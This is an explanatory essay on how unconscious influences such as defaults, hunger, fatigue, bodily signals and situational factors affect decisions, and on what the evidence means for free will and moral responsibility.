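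People seem to be poor at reporting how much an anchor, such as an example, affected their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students guessed how others had behaved in three studies, after learning what one person had done. This example strongly influenced their guesses in some cases and had no effect in others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate extent each time.

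Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 papers and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, so about two thirds of nudged people would score above the average for people who were not nudged. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average of published studies is usually too high. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this, the estimate fell to 0.04, which is close to zero.

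The corrected average doesn't mean that every nudge fails, because the effects varied a lot between studies. In a separate analysis, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials with all the trials run by two large American nudge units, including those that never reached a journal. The published trials raised the take-up of things like vaccinations and savings plans by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the units' trials raised it by 1.4. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to what a typical nudge does. Changing a default can have a much larger effect, as the organ-donation survey suggests, so an average over all nudges is a poor estimate of what defaults do.

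### Race and the job applicant

Some influences on choice, such as a job applicant's race, matter because people ought to reject them. Researchers have often tested for racial bias in hiring by sending employers equally good applications under names that suggest different races. In 2017 Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 28 such experiments in the United States. White applicants received 36% more invitations to interview than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants had not narrowed since 1989.

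This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers controlled the applications and the employers were making real decisions. Studies of real trials are harder to interpret. Mudrik and colleagues cite analyses in which a defendant's race and gender affected the sentence, but defendants may also differ in ways court records don't show.

The hiring experiments do not show what the employers knew about their own motives. Some may have deliberately turned down Black applicants, while others may have thought they were judging only qualifications. Both would produce the same gap in invitations, so the 36% figure does not measure unconscious bias.

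### A dime in the phone booth

Other experiments suggest that trivial features of a situation affect how well people behave. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick them up, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

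Later studies did not reliably reproduce this effect, although one so large should be easy to reproduce. Blevins and Murphy found no link between finding a dime and helping in 1974. In 1975, Levin and Isen reported that people who had found a dime were more likely to post a letter someone had left behind, but Weyant and Clark failed to reproduce this in 1977. The original experiment had only 41 people, so the safest conclusion is that a small piece of luck may make people slightly more helpful, and that the effect is much smaller than the famous figures.

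Evidence about bystanders has held up better. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, including when they heard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation.

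According to Nisbett and Wilson, Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. When the researchers described the experiments to a new group, that group also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Some participants may have been ashamed to admit the influence, but the new group had no such reason to deny it and still missed the effect.

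Even so, not everyone would reject the influence once they knew about it. A person who hears a stranger in trouble and knows that five others can hear too may reasonably think that one of them has already gone to help. If that is why she stays in her seat, she is responding to a reason, though perhaps a bad one, whereas she is not if the others' presence simply makes her freeze. A count of bystanders who failed to help would include her in either case.

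## How do hunger, fatigue and signals from the body affect decisions?

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, including hunger, tiredness and a racing heart. People often notice these feelings without suspecting that they affect unrelated decisions. For example, a judge may know that she is hungry and still believe that she is ruling only on the merits of the case.

### The parole judges

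*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, most of them on parole requests. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal.

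The researchers suggested that judges who are tired of deciding choose the easiest ruling, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for rejections, with written verdicts almost twice as long. But nobody measured how tired or hungry the judges were, and since every break included a meal, the data can't separate the effects of rest from those of food. The researchers also surveyed lawyers and parole board members, and neither group knew that a prisoner's place in the queue made a difference.

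The "hungry judge" soon became a standard example of human irrationality, but it also met with disbelief because the reported effect was so large. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens as saying that if hunger affected people this much, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard offered a simpler explanation in 2011. After interviewing people involved in the hearings, they reported that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. By their count, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time and those with one succeeded 35% of the time. This could explain some of the fall but probably not all of it, because even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented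 ones, those averages would produce a drop of 20 points, not 65. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after accounting for lawyers, but they didn't report how much smaller it became.

Another explanation is that judges were managing their time. Suppose a favourable ruling takes seven minutes, a rejection takes five, and a judge has six minutes left before lunch. If she can estimate how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, she will start a short case and leave a long one until after lunch. The last ruling before lunch will then be a rejection and the first one afterwards will be favourable, even if hunger has no effect on her decisions.

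Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a perfectly rational judge who worked in this way, using the timings from the original study. The simulated judge's favourable rulings fell about as steeply as the real ones. However, the simulation assumed that judges knew about cases in advance, whereas Danziger and colleagues report that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Without advance knowledge, the simulation produced a fall of only about 15%, and even this depended partly on the original researchers' decision to drop the last 5% of cases in each session.

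Newer data from the same parole system suggest that the effect is real but smaller. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 newly collected rulings from 2005 to 2008. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. Prisoners with lawyers did tend to appear earlier, but after adjusting for this and for the facts in the case file, the researchers estimated that each extra place in the queue lowered a prisoner's chances of release by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points for ten places. If judges were putting off long cases, as Glöckner proposed, the cases early in a session should have been longer, but they weren't. The fall also remained, though smaller, when the researchers left out the last three cases of each session.

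Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so a study by an independent team with its own data would be a valuable check. Meier and colleagues also cite research on asylum courts that found the opposite pattern, in which judges were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants.

Even if case order affects parole decisions, fatigue may not be the reason. *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) reanalysed the 2011 data with a formal model in which tired judges fall back on the status quo. According to Meier and colleagues, the reanalysis reproduced the main pattern, but the model did not fit it entirely, because judges were more likely to grant parole if they had just granted it to the previous prisoner. The parole data support a moderate effect of case order. Hunger, fatigue and mood are among the possible causes, and nobody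 has isolated the effect of hunger.

### Does self-control run out?

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and others introduced in 1998. It holds that self-control relies on a limited store, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Some supporters linked the store to blood sugar, which would explain why food might restore a judge's patience. However, *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that later meta-analyses have cast doubt on that link.

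Hundreds of small experiments seemed to support the theory of ego depletion. Large groups of laboratories later tested it together, using methods fixed in advance. The first of these tests, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), involved 23 laboratories and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Supporters objected that its tasks were unusual. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, therefore asked specialists in ego depletion to propose tasks, and 36 laboratories chose between the best-rated ones. In some laboratories, people crossed out every letter "e" in a text, under easier or harder rules, and the researchers then timed how long they persisted at unsolvable puzzles. In others, people wrote a story, with or without awkward restrictions on the letters they could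 use, and then answered questions that needed careful estimation. The effect was again too small to distinguish from zero, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size the researchers had expected. The exclusion rules removed 30% of the sample. With everyone included, the effect was detectable but still tiny.

Two other projects did find an effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports a small one across 12 laboratories. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required them to look away from something that drew their eyes, then took a test of self-control. The effect was moderate and nearly the same in all 14 samples.

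The last column of the table converts each effect into the chance that a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. A figure of 50% would mean no effect.

| | Participants | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance that the depleted person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
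| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| *Revisiting Ego Depletion* | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

Defenders of the theory see the newest result as a vindication. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) had already described replication as well established, and it presents the theory as now more about conserving energy than running out of it. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who took part in the 36-laboratory project, finds the new result very convincing but argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that people are mentally exhausted after so much sustained effort. The original theory, by contrast, was about a resource that drains within minutes.

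Inzlicht's argument is stronger. People already knew that long, hard mental work is tiring. The surprising claim was that a few minutes of self-control would be too, and that claim has failed its largest tests. Ordinary fatigue could still have affected the judges, who heard cases for hours, but its effect is unlikely to have been as large as first reported. Glöckner puts the original fall in favourable rulings at 1.96 standard deviations, about six times the effect of 30 to 40 minutes of hard work in the laboratory.

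### Doctors late in the day

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in medicine, where the easy option is often a prescription. According to *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, earlier studies found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. In the best known of these studies, published in 2014, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues examined more than 21,000 visits for respiratory infections. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a morning or afternoon session than in the first.

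Fatigue isn't the only possible cause. Patients who come at the end of a session may differ from those who come at the start, and a doctor who is running late has less time to explain why an antibiotic won't help, however alert she feels. Most studies of this kind also used existing records, without predictions fixed in advance.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to avoid these problems by studying a national telephone service whose staff decide how urgently callers need care. The work is demanding and repetitive, and the service's shift schedule made it close to chance whether some callers reached a fresh or a tired member of staff. The researchers predicted that tired staff would rate cases as more urgent and would more often give their usual rating. Neither happened, and the data clearly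 favoured no effect. The study doesn't rule out an effect of fatigue on doctors who see patients in person, some of whom may be hoping for a prescription, but it is strong evidence against the idea that making one decision after another generally makes people's judgement worse.

Time of day has small but measurable effects on thinking. Hans Henrik Sievertsen, Francesca Gino and Marco Piovesan used test results from Danish public schools, where the computer timetable largely determined when a class took its test. Scores fell by about 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day, and rose by about 1.7% of a standard deviation after a break of 20 to 30 minutes.

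### Short of sleep

Sleep loss has much larger effects, though they vary by ability. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 articles, Julian Lim and David Dinges found that short-term sleep deprivation increased lapses of simple attention by nearly 0.8 standard deviations, while its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was about 0.1 and too small to distinguish from zero. A person who has been awake all night may therefore still reason fairly well about what she notices, but she is likely to notice less, which is mainly a loss of receptivity to reasons.

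People are also poor judges of how much sleep loss affects them. In an experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, published in 2003, healthy adults spent six hours or less in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, they performed as badly on some tests as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. Unlike the passers-by who chose stockings, they could feel what was affecting them, but their ratings of their own sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days, so they were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

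The evidence that tiredness makes people harsher is much weaker. A 2017 study by Kyoungmin Cho and others reported that American federal judges gave longer sentences on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have usually lost some sleep. Holger Spamann reanalysed the data the following year and found that the result depended on how the researchers had transformed the sentence lengths and which cases they had left out. From 2004 to 2016, a period the original study had not covered, sentences on those Mondays were slightly shorter on average.

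### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that some bodily signals are necessary for choosing well, whereas hunger and fatigue seem to interfere with it. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people learn from good and bad outcomes to associate a kind of option with a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach or sweating palms. When they meet that kind of option again, the reaction returns and steers them towards it or away from it, sometimes before they have thought it through. Damasio based this partly on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. Many of them had normal intelligence but made disastrous decisions about money, work and friends.

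Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result over ten cards |
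|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | $250 down |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 down |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | $250 up |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 up |

Decks A and B look better at first, and players have to learn that they are worse. In 1997 Bechara and colleagues reported a study of ten healthy people and six patients with this kind of brain damage as they played. They recorded small changes in how much the players' skin sweated, and paused the game after 20 cards and then after every ten more to ask what the players knew and felt about the game.

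After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly more just before they reached for a bad deck. They began to prefer the good decks before they could say how the decks differed. At around card 50, most reported a hunch that A and B were riskier, and by card 80 seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they still chose well. None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Three worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people to good choices before conscious knowledge does.

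### Did the players already know?

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the earlier questions were too general, because people may leave out much of what they have noticed, especially if they aren't yet sure of it. In 2004 they repeated the task with 20 healthy people and asked much more specific questions. Players rated each deck on a scale, estimated what they would win and lose from it, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one.

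When players chose well, they could nearly always report enough to justify the choice. They often named a good deck as the best while still sampling the others. The experiment illustrates why Newell and Shanks want tests of awareness to cover the information that actually affects the choice. It removes the main support for the claim that people choose well in this game before they know why, although it can't show that conscious knowledge drove the choices.

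Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis never required the signals to work without conscious knowledge. They pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them, which suggests that knowledge alone is not enough for good decisions.

Another possible explanation is that these patients have trouble changing their minds, whether or not they receive a bodily signal. The heavy losses in the bad decks come only after a run of wins, so a player has to abandon a preference she has already formed. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with damage to the same area did about as well as healthy people.

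Another possible explanation for the sweating is that it reflected how much money was at stake on a card, which was greater in the bad decks of the original game. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but they now sweated more before choosing them.

A more direct test is to study people whose bodies can't produce the signals. Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease that damages the nerves controlling sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. Heims and colleagues reported in 2004 that people with the disease performed normally on the Iowa task. Damasio can answer that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without the body. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test and gives up the idea that the body itself supplies the information.

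### Breath, heartbeat and gut

Bodily rhythms can also affect when people act. Hyeong-Dong Park and colleagues (2020) recorded people's breathing while they pressed a button whenever they liked, in tasks modelled on those of Kornhuber and Libet. People pressed more often while breathing out than while breathing in. This pattern disappeared when they pressed in response to a signal. The readiness potential varied with the phase of the breath, so breathing may be one source of the slow fluctuations in brain activity that precede such movements.

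The heart has a similar influence. Stella Kunzendorf and colleagues (2019) asked people to click through pictures at their own pace to memorise them. People tended to bring up the next picture during systole, the part of the heartbeat when the heart contracts and pumps out blood. This didn't help them remember the pictures better.

These influences are real, and few people would probably notice them. But as in Libet's experiment, people chose only when to act. Neither experiment shows that breathing or heartbeat changes which of two options someone prefers.

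Marie Falkenstein and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to take either a placebo or a supplement designed to change their gut bacteria, and had them play the ultimatum game before and after seven weeks. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People who had taken the supplement became more likely to refuse unequal offers. Random assignment strengthens the evidence that the supplement caused this change, but this is one experiment of modest size, and it doesn't show which changes in the body produced the effect. The change also wasn't obviously for the worse, since refusing an unfair offer can be a reasonable objection.

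### When is a bodily signal worth following?

A feeling that is a good guide to one choice can be a bad guide to another. Hunger is a reason to buy lunch, just as thirst was a reason to choose a drink in the experiments on hidden brand names, but a judge's hunger is not a reason to keep a prisoner in jail. If hunger did lower the rate of parole, that would be a clear case of bias, even though the hunger was an accurate sign that the judge needed food.

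In 2019, Jordan Skrynka and Benjamin Vincent showed that hunger can affect choices about money as well as food. They tested 50 people once after a normal meal and once after going without food, offering them a choice between a reward now and twice as much later. People would wait about 35 days for double the food when they had eaten, but only about three when hungry. That is partly reasonable, because food is worth more to a hungry person today. But hunger also cut the time they would wait for double the money from about 90 days to about 40, although a missed meal has little bearing on what money will be worth in a month.

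The case that bodily signals improve decisions is strongest for people who have a lot of experience and get quick feedback. In a 2016 study, Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues tested 18 traders at a London hedge fund. The traders were better than a comparison group at counting their own heartbeats without taking their pulse, and those who counted most accurately made more money and had lasted longer in the job. The researchers suggest that traders use bodily signals when they decide quickly under risk. This is possible, but the sample was very small, and people can score well on the test by estimating their usual heart rate.

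Barnaby Dunn and colleagues (2010) tested whether sensing the body more accurately leads to better choices. They measured people's bodily reactions before each choice in a card game similar to the Iowa task, and how accurately those people could sense their own heartbeat. People who sensed their heartbeat more accurately made choices that followed their bodily reactions more closely. Accurate sensing went with better choices in people whose reactions favoured the profitable decks, and with worse choices in people whose reactions favoured the losing decks.

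## Do unconscious influences make a choice less free?

Suppose hunger does make a judge slightly less likely to grant parole. She still reads the file and listens to the prisoner, and she would probably release an obviously harmless man however hungry she was. Her hunger may reduce her control without removing it. Some philosophers think this makes her ruling a little less free. Others think it can remove her responsibility if she doesn't know what is wrong with her ruling. Sceptics such as Robert Sapolsky think that influences like this together leave us with no freedom at all.

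### Why awareness might matter

Mudrik and colleagues set aside their doubts about the experiments and ask what would follow if the findings were true. They give two reasons why awareness could matter to freedom. The first is control, because people who know what they have decided can reconsider it, and people who know what is influencing them can do something about it. For example, a judge who knows that she becomes harsher before lunch can eat earlier. The second is responsiveness to reasons, because a judge who doesn't know that hunger is affecting her rulings can't ask whether it should.

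Most of the papers Mudrik and colleagues reviewed concern influences whose effect people don't notice. They consider this lack of awareness the main potential threat to free will from such studies, because it means the reasons people would give for a decision don't fully explain it. But a decision can respond to reasons without depending only on them. A judge's sentence may partly reflect the defendant's race and still depend on how dangerous the defendant is.

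They add the condition that unconscious influences must not also distort the other reasons. They cite evidence that people perceive Black men as bigger and more threatening than white men. A judge with this bias might believe she is responding to danger when she is still partly responding to race.

Mudrik and colleagues conclude that studies of unconscious influences can't refute free will in general, because that would require showing that people never respond to reasons or never control what they do. The studies can show that people are less free in particular circumstances. Mudrik and colleagues also think that learning about an influence can make people freer, because it lets them guard against it.

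This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the experiments rule out free will. It is less useful for judging individual cases, because it doesn't specify how many reasons a person must be able to take into account. It also depends on the claim that freedom comes in degrees, which defenders of a threshold deny.

### What would show that a choice was unfree?

Mudrik and colleagues describe two findings that would be strong evidence that a particular choice was unfree.

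- **A hidden prime that defeats a person's preference.** The prime would have to make people choose something that conflicts with their conscious preferences, in a decision they have reasons to care about. Reminding thirsty people of iced tea wouldn't count. Ideally, people would be unable to overcome the prime even after learning about it.
- **A known nudge that people can't resist.** Shoppers would have to keep choosing the snack bar in the middle of the display even though they knew about the bias and had a reason not to act on it.

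Neither finding exists yet. The closest test of a hidden prime had the opposite result, since a warning was enough to protect thirsty students from the influence of a hidden brand name.

A choice could pass both of these demanding tests and still be less free than it seemed. A driver who doesn't know that her brakes have failed might have avoided a crash if someone had warned her, but this doesn't mean that she had control of the car. Similarly, if people can resist a nudge after a warning, we know that they can regain control, but not how much they had before.

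### Forty people who follow the default

A large effect on a group can look like a large loss of freedom for each of its members. In the organ-donation survey by Johnson and Goldstein, 82% of people agreed to donate when they were donors by default, and 42% when they were not. Imagine 100 such people, and assume that nobody moves against the default by refusing only because the form says yes or agreeing only because it says no. They then fall into three groups:

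- **42 consent either way**, since 42 consent even when the default is "not a donor".
- **18 refuse either way**, since 18 refuse even when the default is "donor".
- **40 follow the default.**

If five people moved against the default, the groups would be 37, 13 and 45, plus those five. So 40 is the lowest number of followers that fits the percentages. The survey was also small, with 161 participants. If the researchers divided them evenly between the three versions of the form, the true gap could plausibly be from about 23 to 57 points.

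Even an exact figure wouldn't show how free the followers were. The table describes four invented people who all leave the form at "not a donor".

| | Why they leave it | What would make them change it | What they do if the default is "donor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | She takes the default as official advice | Learning that hospitals need donors | Stays a donor |
| Ivan | He can't bear to think about his death | Almost nothing | Stays a donor |
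| Rosa | She clicks through without thinking | A friend's passing remark | Stays a donor |
| Samir | He clicks through without thinking | Deciding that his religion allows donation | Opts out |

Gita, Ivan and Rosa are among the 40, and Samir is among the 18 who refuse either way.

Modal measures, which are based on possible worlds, grade freedom by how different things would have to be before a person acted on a good reason to do otherwise. Gita and Rosa score high, because a modest reason would be enough to make either of them choose differently. Ivan scores low. Kaiserman's causal measure instead depends on how much reasons contributed to what each person actually did. Gita still scores high, because she acted on what she took to be advice. Rosa scores low, because she left the form alone out of inertia. Samir also scores low, even though he got the result he wanted and would have got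 it under either default. Ivan is somewhere in between, because avoiding distress is a reason of a sort.

The two kinds of measure therefore give different results for Rosa, and Samir, who isn't one of the 40, lacks freedom by the causal measure. The survey percentages would be the same whether all the followers were like Gita or all were like Ivan. They would also be the same if there were no fixed groups and each person had an 82% chance of consenting under one default and 42% under the other. In that case, the default would change everyone's odds of consenting but wouldn't determine anyone's choice.

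A libertarian might ask whether the followers were torn. Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, accepts that unconscious influences on decisions are common, but thinks the question of free will is about torn decisions. He points out that we do most things, such as putting on a seatbelt, without consciously deciding to, and that life would be unbearable otherwise. Rosa's click seems similar to putting on a seatbelt. Gita may have felt torn, but nobody asked the real participants whether they did.

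When the form had no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed to donate. If these included the 42 who consent either way and none of the 18 who refuse either way, then 37 of the 40 followers would have consented if asked directly. The "not a donor" default would then have given 37 people a result they would not have chosen, while the "donor" default would have done this to only three. Both defaults influenced the same 40 people, so they may be equally bad for freedom if freedom is control over how one decides. But if freedom is getting what one would choose when asked, the "donor" default is much better.

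### Does a warning restore control?

If people have less control because they are unaware of an influence, telling them about it should help. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* with a hypothetical form about medical care at the end of life. The form came with the pain-relief options already ticked for some people and the life-prolonging options ticked for others. Some learned about these defaults before they filled in the form, and others only afterwards. In the warning, participants learned that others had the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked boxes as a recommendation.

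The table shows how often people chose comfort over prolonging life, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| | Comfort by default | Prolonging life by default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning beforehand | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warning beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |

The warning reduced the gap by less than half. People told about the default only afterwards then filled in a blank form, and a gap of 11 points remained. But the default had no effect on people's overall goal for their care. More than 75% chose comfort whichever boxes were ticked, so the default seems to have influenced the details on which they had less settled views. The participants were university alumni and *New York Times* readers, and other people might have been easier to sway.

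Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled results from 23 publications, covering 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges were slightly more effective than covert ones, by about 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared under some corrections for publication bias and grew under another, and studies that included a group without a nudge showed no clear difference between the two. The safest conclusion is that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges much. That conclusion applies mostly to defaults, which accounted for 88% of the results, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

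People may follow a nudge they know about because they have no reason to resist it. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar offered free hot chocolate to 209 people at a university. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, 90% had whipped cream if it came as standard and 2% if they had to ask for it. The difference implies that 88 people in 100 followed a default they had been told about. Most of them probably didn't mind either way, so it would be odd to conclude that they had lost control over their choice.

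In another experiment, they asked 779 people to imagine renting a flat and choosing from a list of upgrades. People chose 8.8 upgrades on average when the upgrades were included by default and 4.5 when they had to add them. Those who learned what the landlord was trying to achieve saw a reason to be wary and chose fewer of the luxury upgrades, which mainly benefited him. But the gap between the two defaults was just as large for them.

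Steffel and colleagues think that people first look for reasons to keep the default, and that even those aware of this tendency don't know how to correct for it. Defaults had less effect when the researchers prompted people to say which option they preferred and why. This suggests that people can resist defaults but need a method as well as a warning. If so, Mudrik and colleagues are only partly right that knowing about an influence makes people freer.

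People who keep a disclosed default may sometimes be responding to reasons. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports three experiments in which people opted out less often when whoever set the default was open about it. When the default was not disclosed, people tended to see its source as less sincere. If people treat a default partly as advice, it makes sense for them to give it more weight when its source seems honest.

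### Seminarians in a hurry

Situationists argue that features of a situation with no moral importance have a powerful effect on how people behave. Warmke (2022), in *Responsibility and Situationism*, describes some of the best-known evidence:

- Stanley Milgram's participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks for wrong answers. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued up to 450 volts, long after he had stopped responding.
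- John Darley and Daniel Batson sent trainee priests across a campus to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, they passed a man slumped in an alleyway. Help came from 63% of those in little hurry, 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those in a great hurry.
- Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon had someone wearing a cast drop a stack of books. In normal conditions 80% of passers-by helped, but only 16% did so beside a noisy lawnmower.
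- Robert Baron asked shoppers for change for a dollar. Among women, 17% gave it outside a clothes shop and 61% near a shop that smelled of cookies or cinnamon rolls.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Darley and Batson's study had only 40 participants, and the 10% helping rate among those in a great hurry was one person out of ten. The similar experiment with dimes in phone booths did not replicate reliably, so the effect of the smell of baking should also be treated with caution.

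If even some of the findings are sound, they raise a problem for theories that explain freedom as responsiveness to reasons. Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, considers this threat genuine. Dana Nelkin describes the worry as one about people who seem stuck, acting for bad reasons and perhaps unable to act for good ones.

Whether a hurried trainee is less free depends on how the hurry affected him, and Warmke separates several possibilities. If the trainee didn't notice the man, he may have an excuse, but his capacity to respond to reasons could be intact, just as it would be if a metal screen had hidden the man. If he noticed the man but didn't see the man's condition as a reason to stop, that would be a failure of receptivity. If he saw that he ought to stop and still hurried on, that would be a failure of reactivity. The percentages don't show which of these happened.

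Defenders of free will usually reply by considering how people would act in other possible situations. Even in a hurry, the trainee would surely have stopped for a man on fire. Milgram's participants might have refused to continue if the man had shared their father's name. If people would respond to enough such reasons, they have the capacity that freedom requires but failed to use it. We don't usually excuse that kind of failure. The philosopher David Brink compares it to an error of performance rather than a lack of competence.

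Warmke's own version of this view, which he calls "pessimistic realism", is that people are generally free, but trivial things make them worse at using their freedom than they like to think, so we should perhaps blame them less harshly. He admits that if someone constantly failed to respond to good reasons because of smells and noises, at some point it would be hard to believe that the underlying capacity was intact. He also imagines someone slipping him a drug that makes him less attentive to others for half an hour. He keeps his capacities in the ordinary sense, but the drug still seems to be an excuse. If it is, it's hard to see why a loud lawnmower couldn't be at least a partial one.

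### Which circumstances should stay the same?

*Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons* (Sartorio 2018) identifies a further problem with the appeal to possible worlds. To find out what the trainee could respond to, we have to imagine him in different circumstances, but we need to know which of the actual ones to keep.

Suppose a man in a hurry walks past someone who needs help, and we want to know whether he could have responded to reasons to stop while in a hurry. If we imagine him without the hurry, Darley and Batson's figures suggest that he would be much more likely to help, but that doesn't tell us what he could do while hurried. If we keep every circumstance the same, including his own condition, we learn only that he walks past. We need a principled way to decide which features to hold fixed, and Sartorio thinks theories that explain freedom as responsiveness to reasons don't have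 one.

Vargas proposes to test the trainee in other situations where he is also in a hurry. This standard is sensible, since a person can drive well by day and badly at night, and a crash at midnight raises questions about his night driving. The standard also makes it more likely that a situation will count as reducing someone's freedom. But we still have to decide what kind of situation the trainee was in. He might respond well when he is late for lunch and badly when an experimenter has told him that people are waiting for his talk.

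Sartorio herself looks at what actually caused the action, including the absence of reasons against it. If the trainee walked on partly because the man was not on fire, he was sensitive to at least some reasons. This approach avoids defining freedom by a chosen set of possible worlds. But the natural way to find out whether the absence of fire made a difference is to ask what the trainee would have done if the man had been on fire. In practice, someone who applies her theory may need to make many of the same guesses as her opponents. Like them, she must also say how wide a range of reasons is enough.

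### Must people know what makes an act wrong?

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that some kinds of unawareness can remove responsibility, not just reduce it. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, he argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of facts that make it right or wrong. They need to be aware of only some of these facts, as Caruso (2015) explains in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*.

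Levy's argument rests on the theory that conscious information can interact with everything else a person believes and cares about, while unconscious information affects behaviour inflexibly. Suppose Helen has learned that a guest is allergic to nuts. If she is conscious of this while shopping, she can check labels, change the menu or phone the guest. If the information affects her only unconsciously, it might at most make her reach for a different cake without knowing why.

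Levy thinks awareness matters on both main views of what responsibility requires. On one view, responsibility requires control, and people can't control the moral character of what they do unless they are conscious of the relevant facts. On the other, an act must express who the person is, and an unconscious attitude isn't enough for that. In *The importance of awareness*, Levy argues that holding a value partly means having dispositions that conscious processes produce, so we should look for a person's values among the attitudes she is conscious of.

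Nora seems to meet Levy's condition. The moral significance of her vote comes from what the candidates would do for the schools, and she was thinking about that. The order of the names affected her, but it has no moral significance, so she didn't need to know about it.

An employer might reject a Black applicant because of race while sincerely believing that he is judging only qualifications. The rejection is wrong because of the role race played, and he isn't conscious of that role. On Levy's view, the employer seems not to be directly responsible for the discrimination, even if the influence was small and he could easily have resisted it. Mudrik and colleagues could say instead that he was somewhat less free than an openly racist employer but still deserves much of the blame.

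Levy accepts that people are responsible less often than we tend to think. But we often blame people precisely for failing to notice something. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient doesn't know she is doing it. Someone who shares Levy's view could blame her for an earlier decision, such as skipping the count because she wanted to go home. But if she forgot the count, she made no such decision. Similarly, the employer might be to blame for ignoring what he had read about bias in hiring, though not if he had never read about it.

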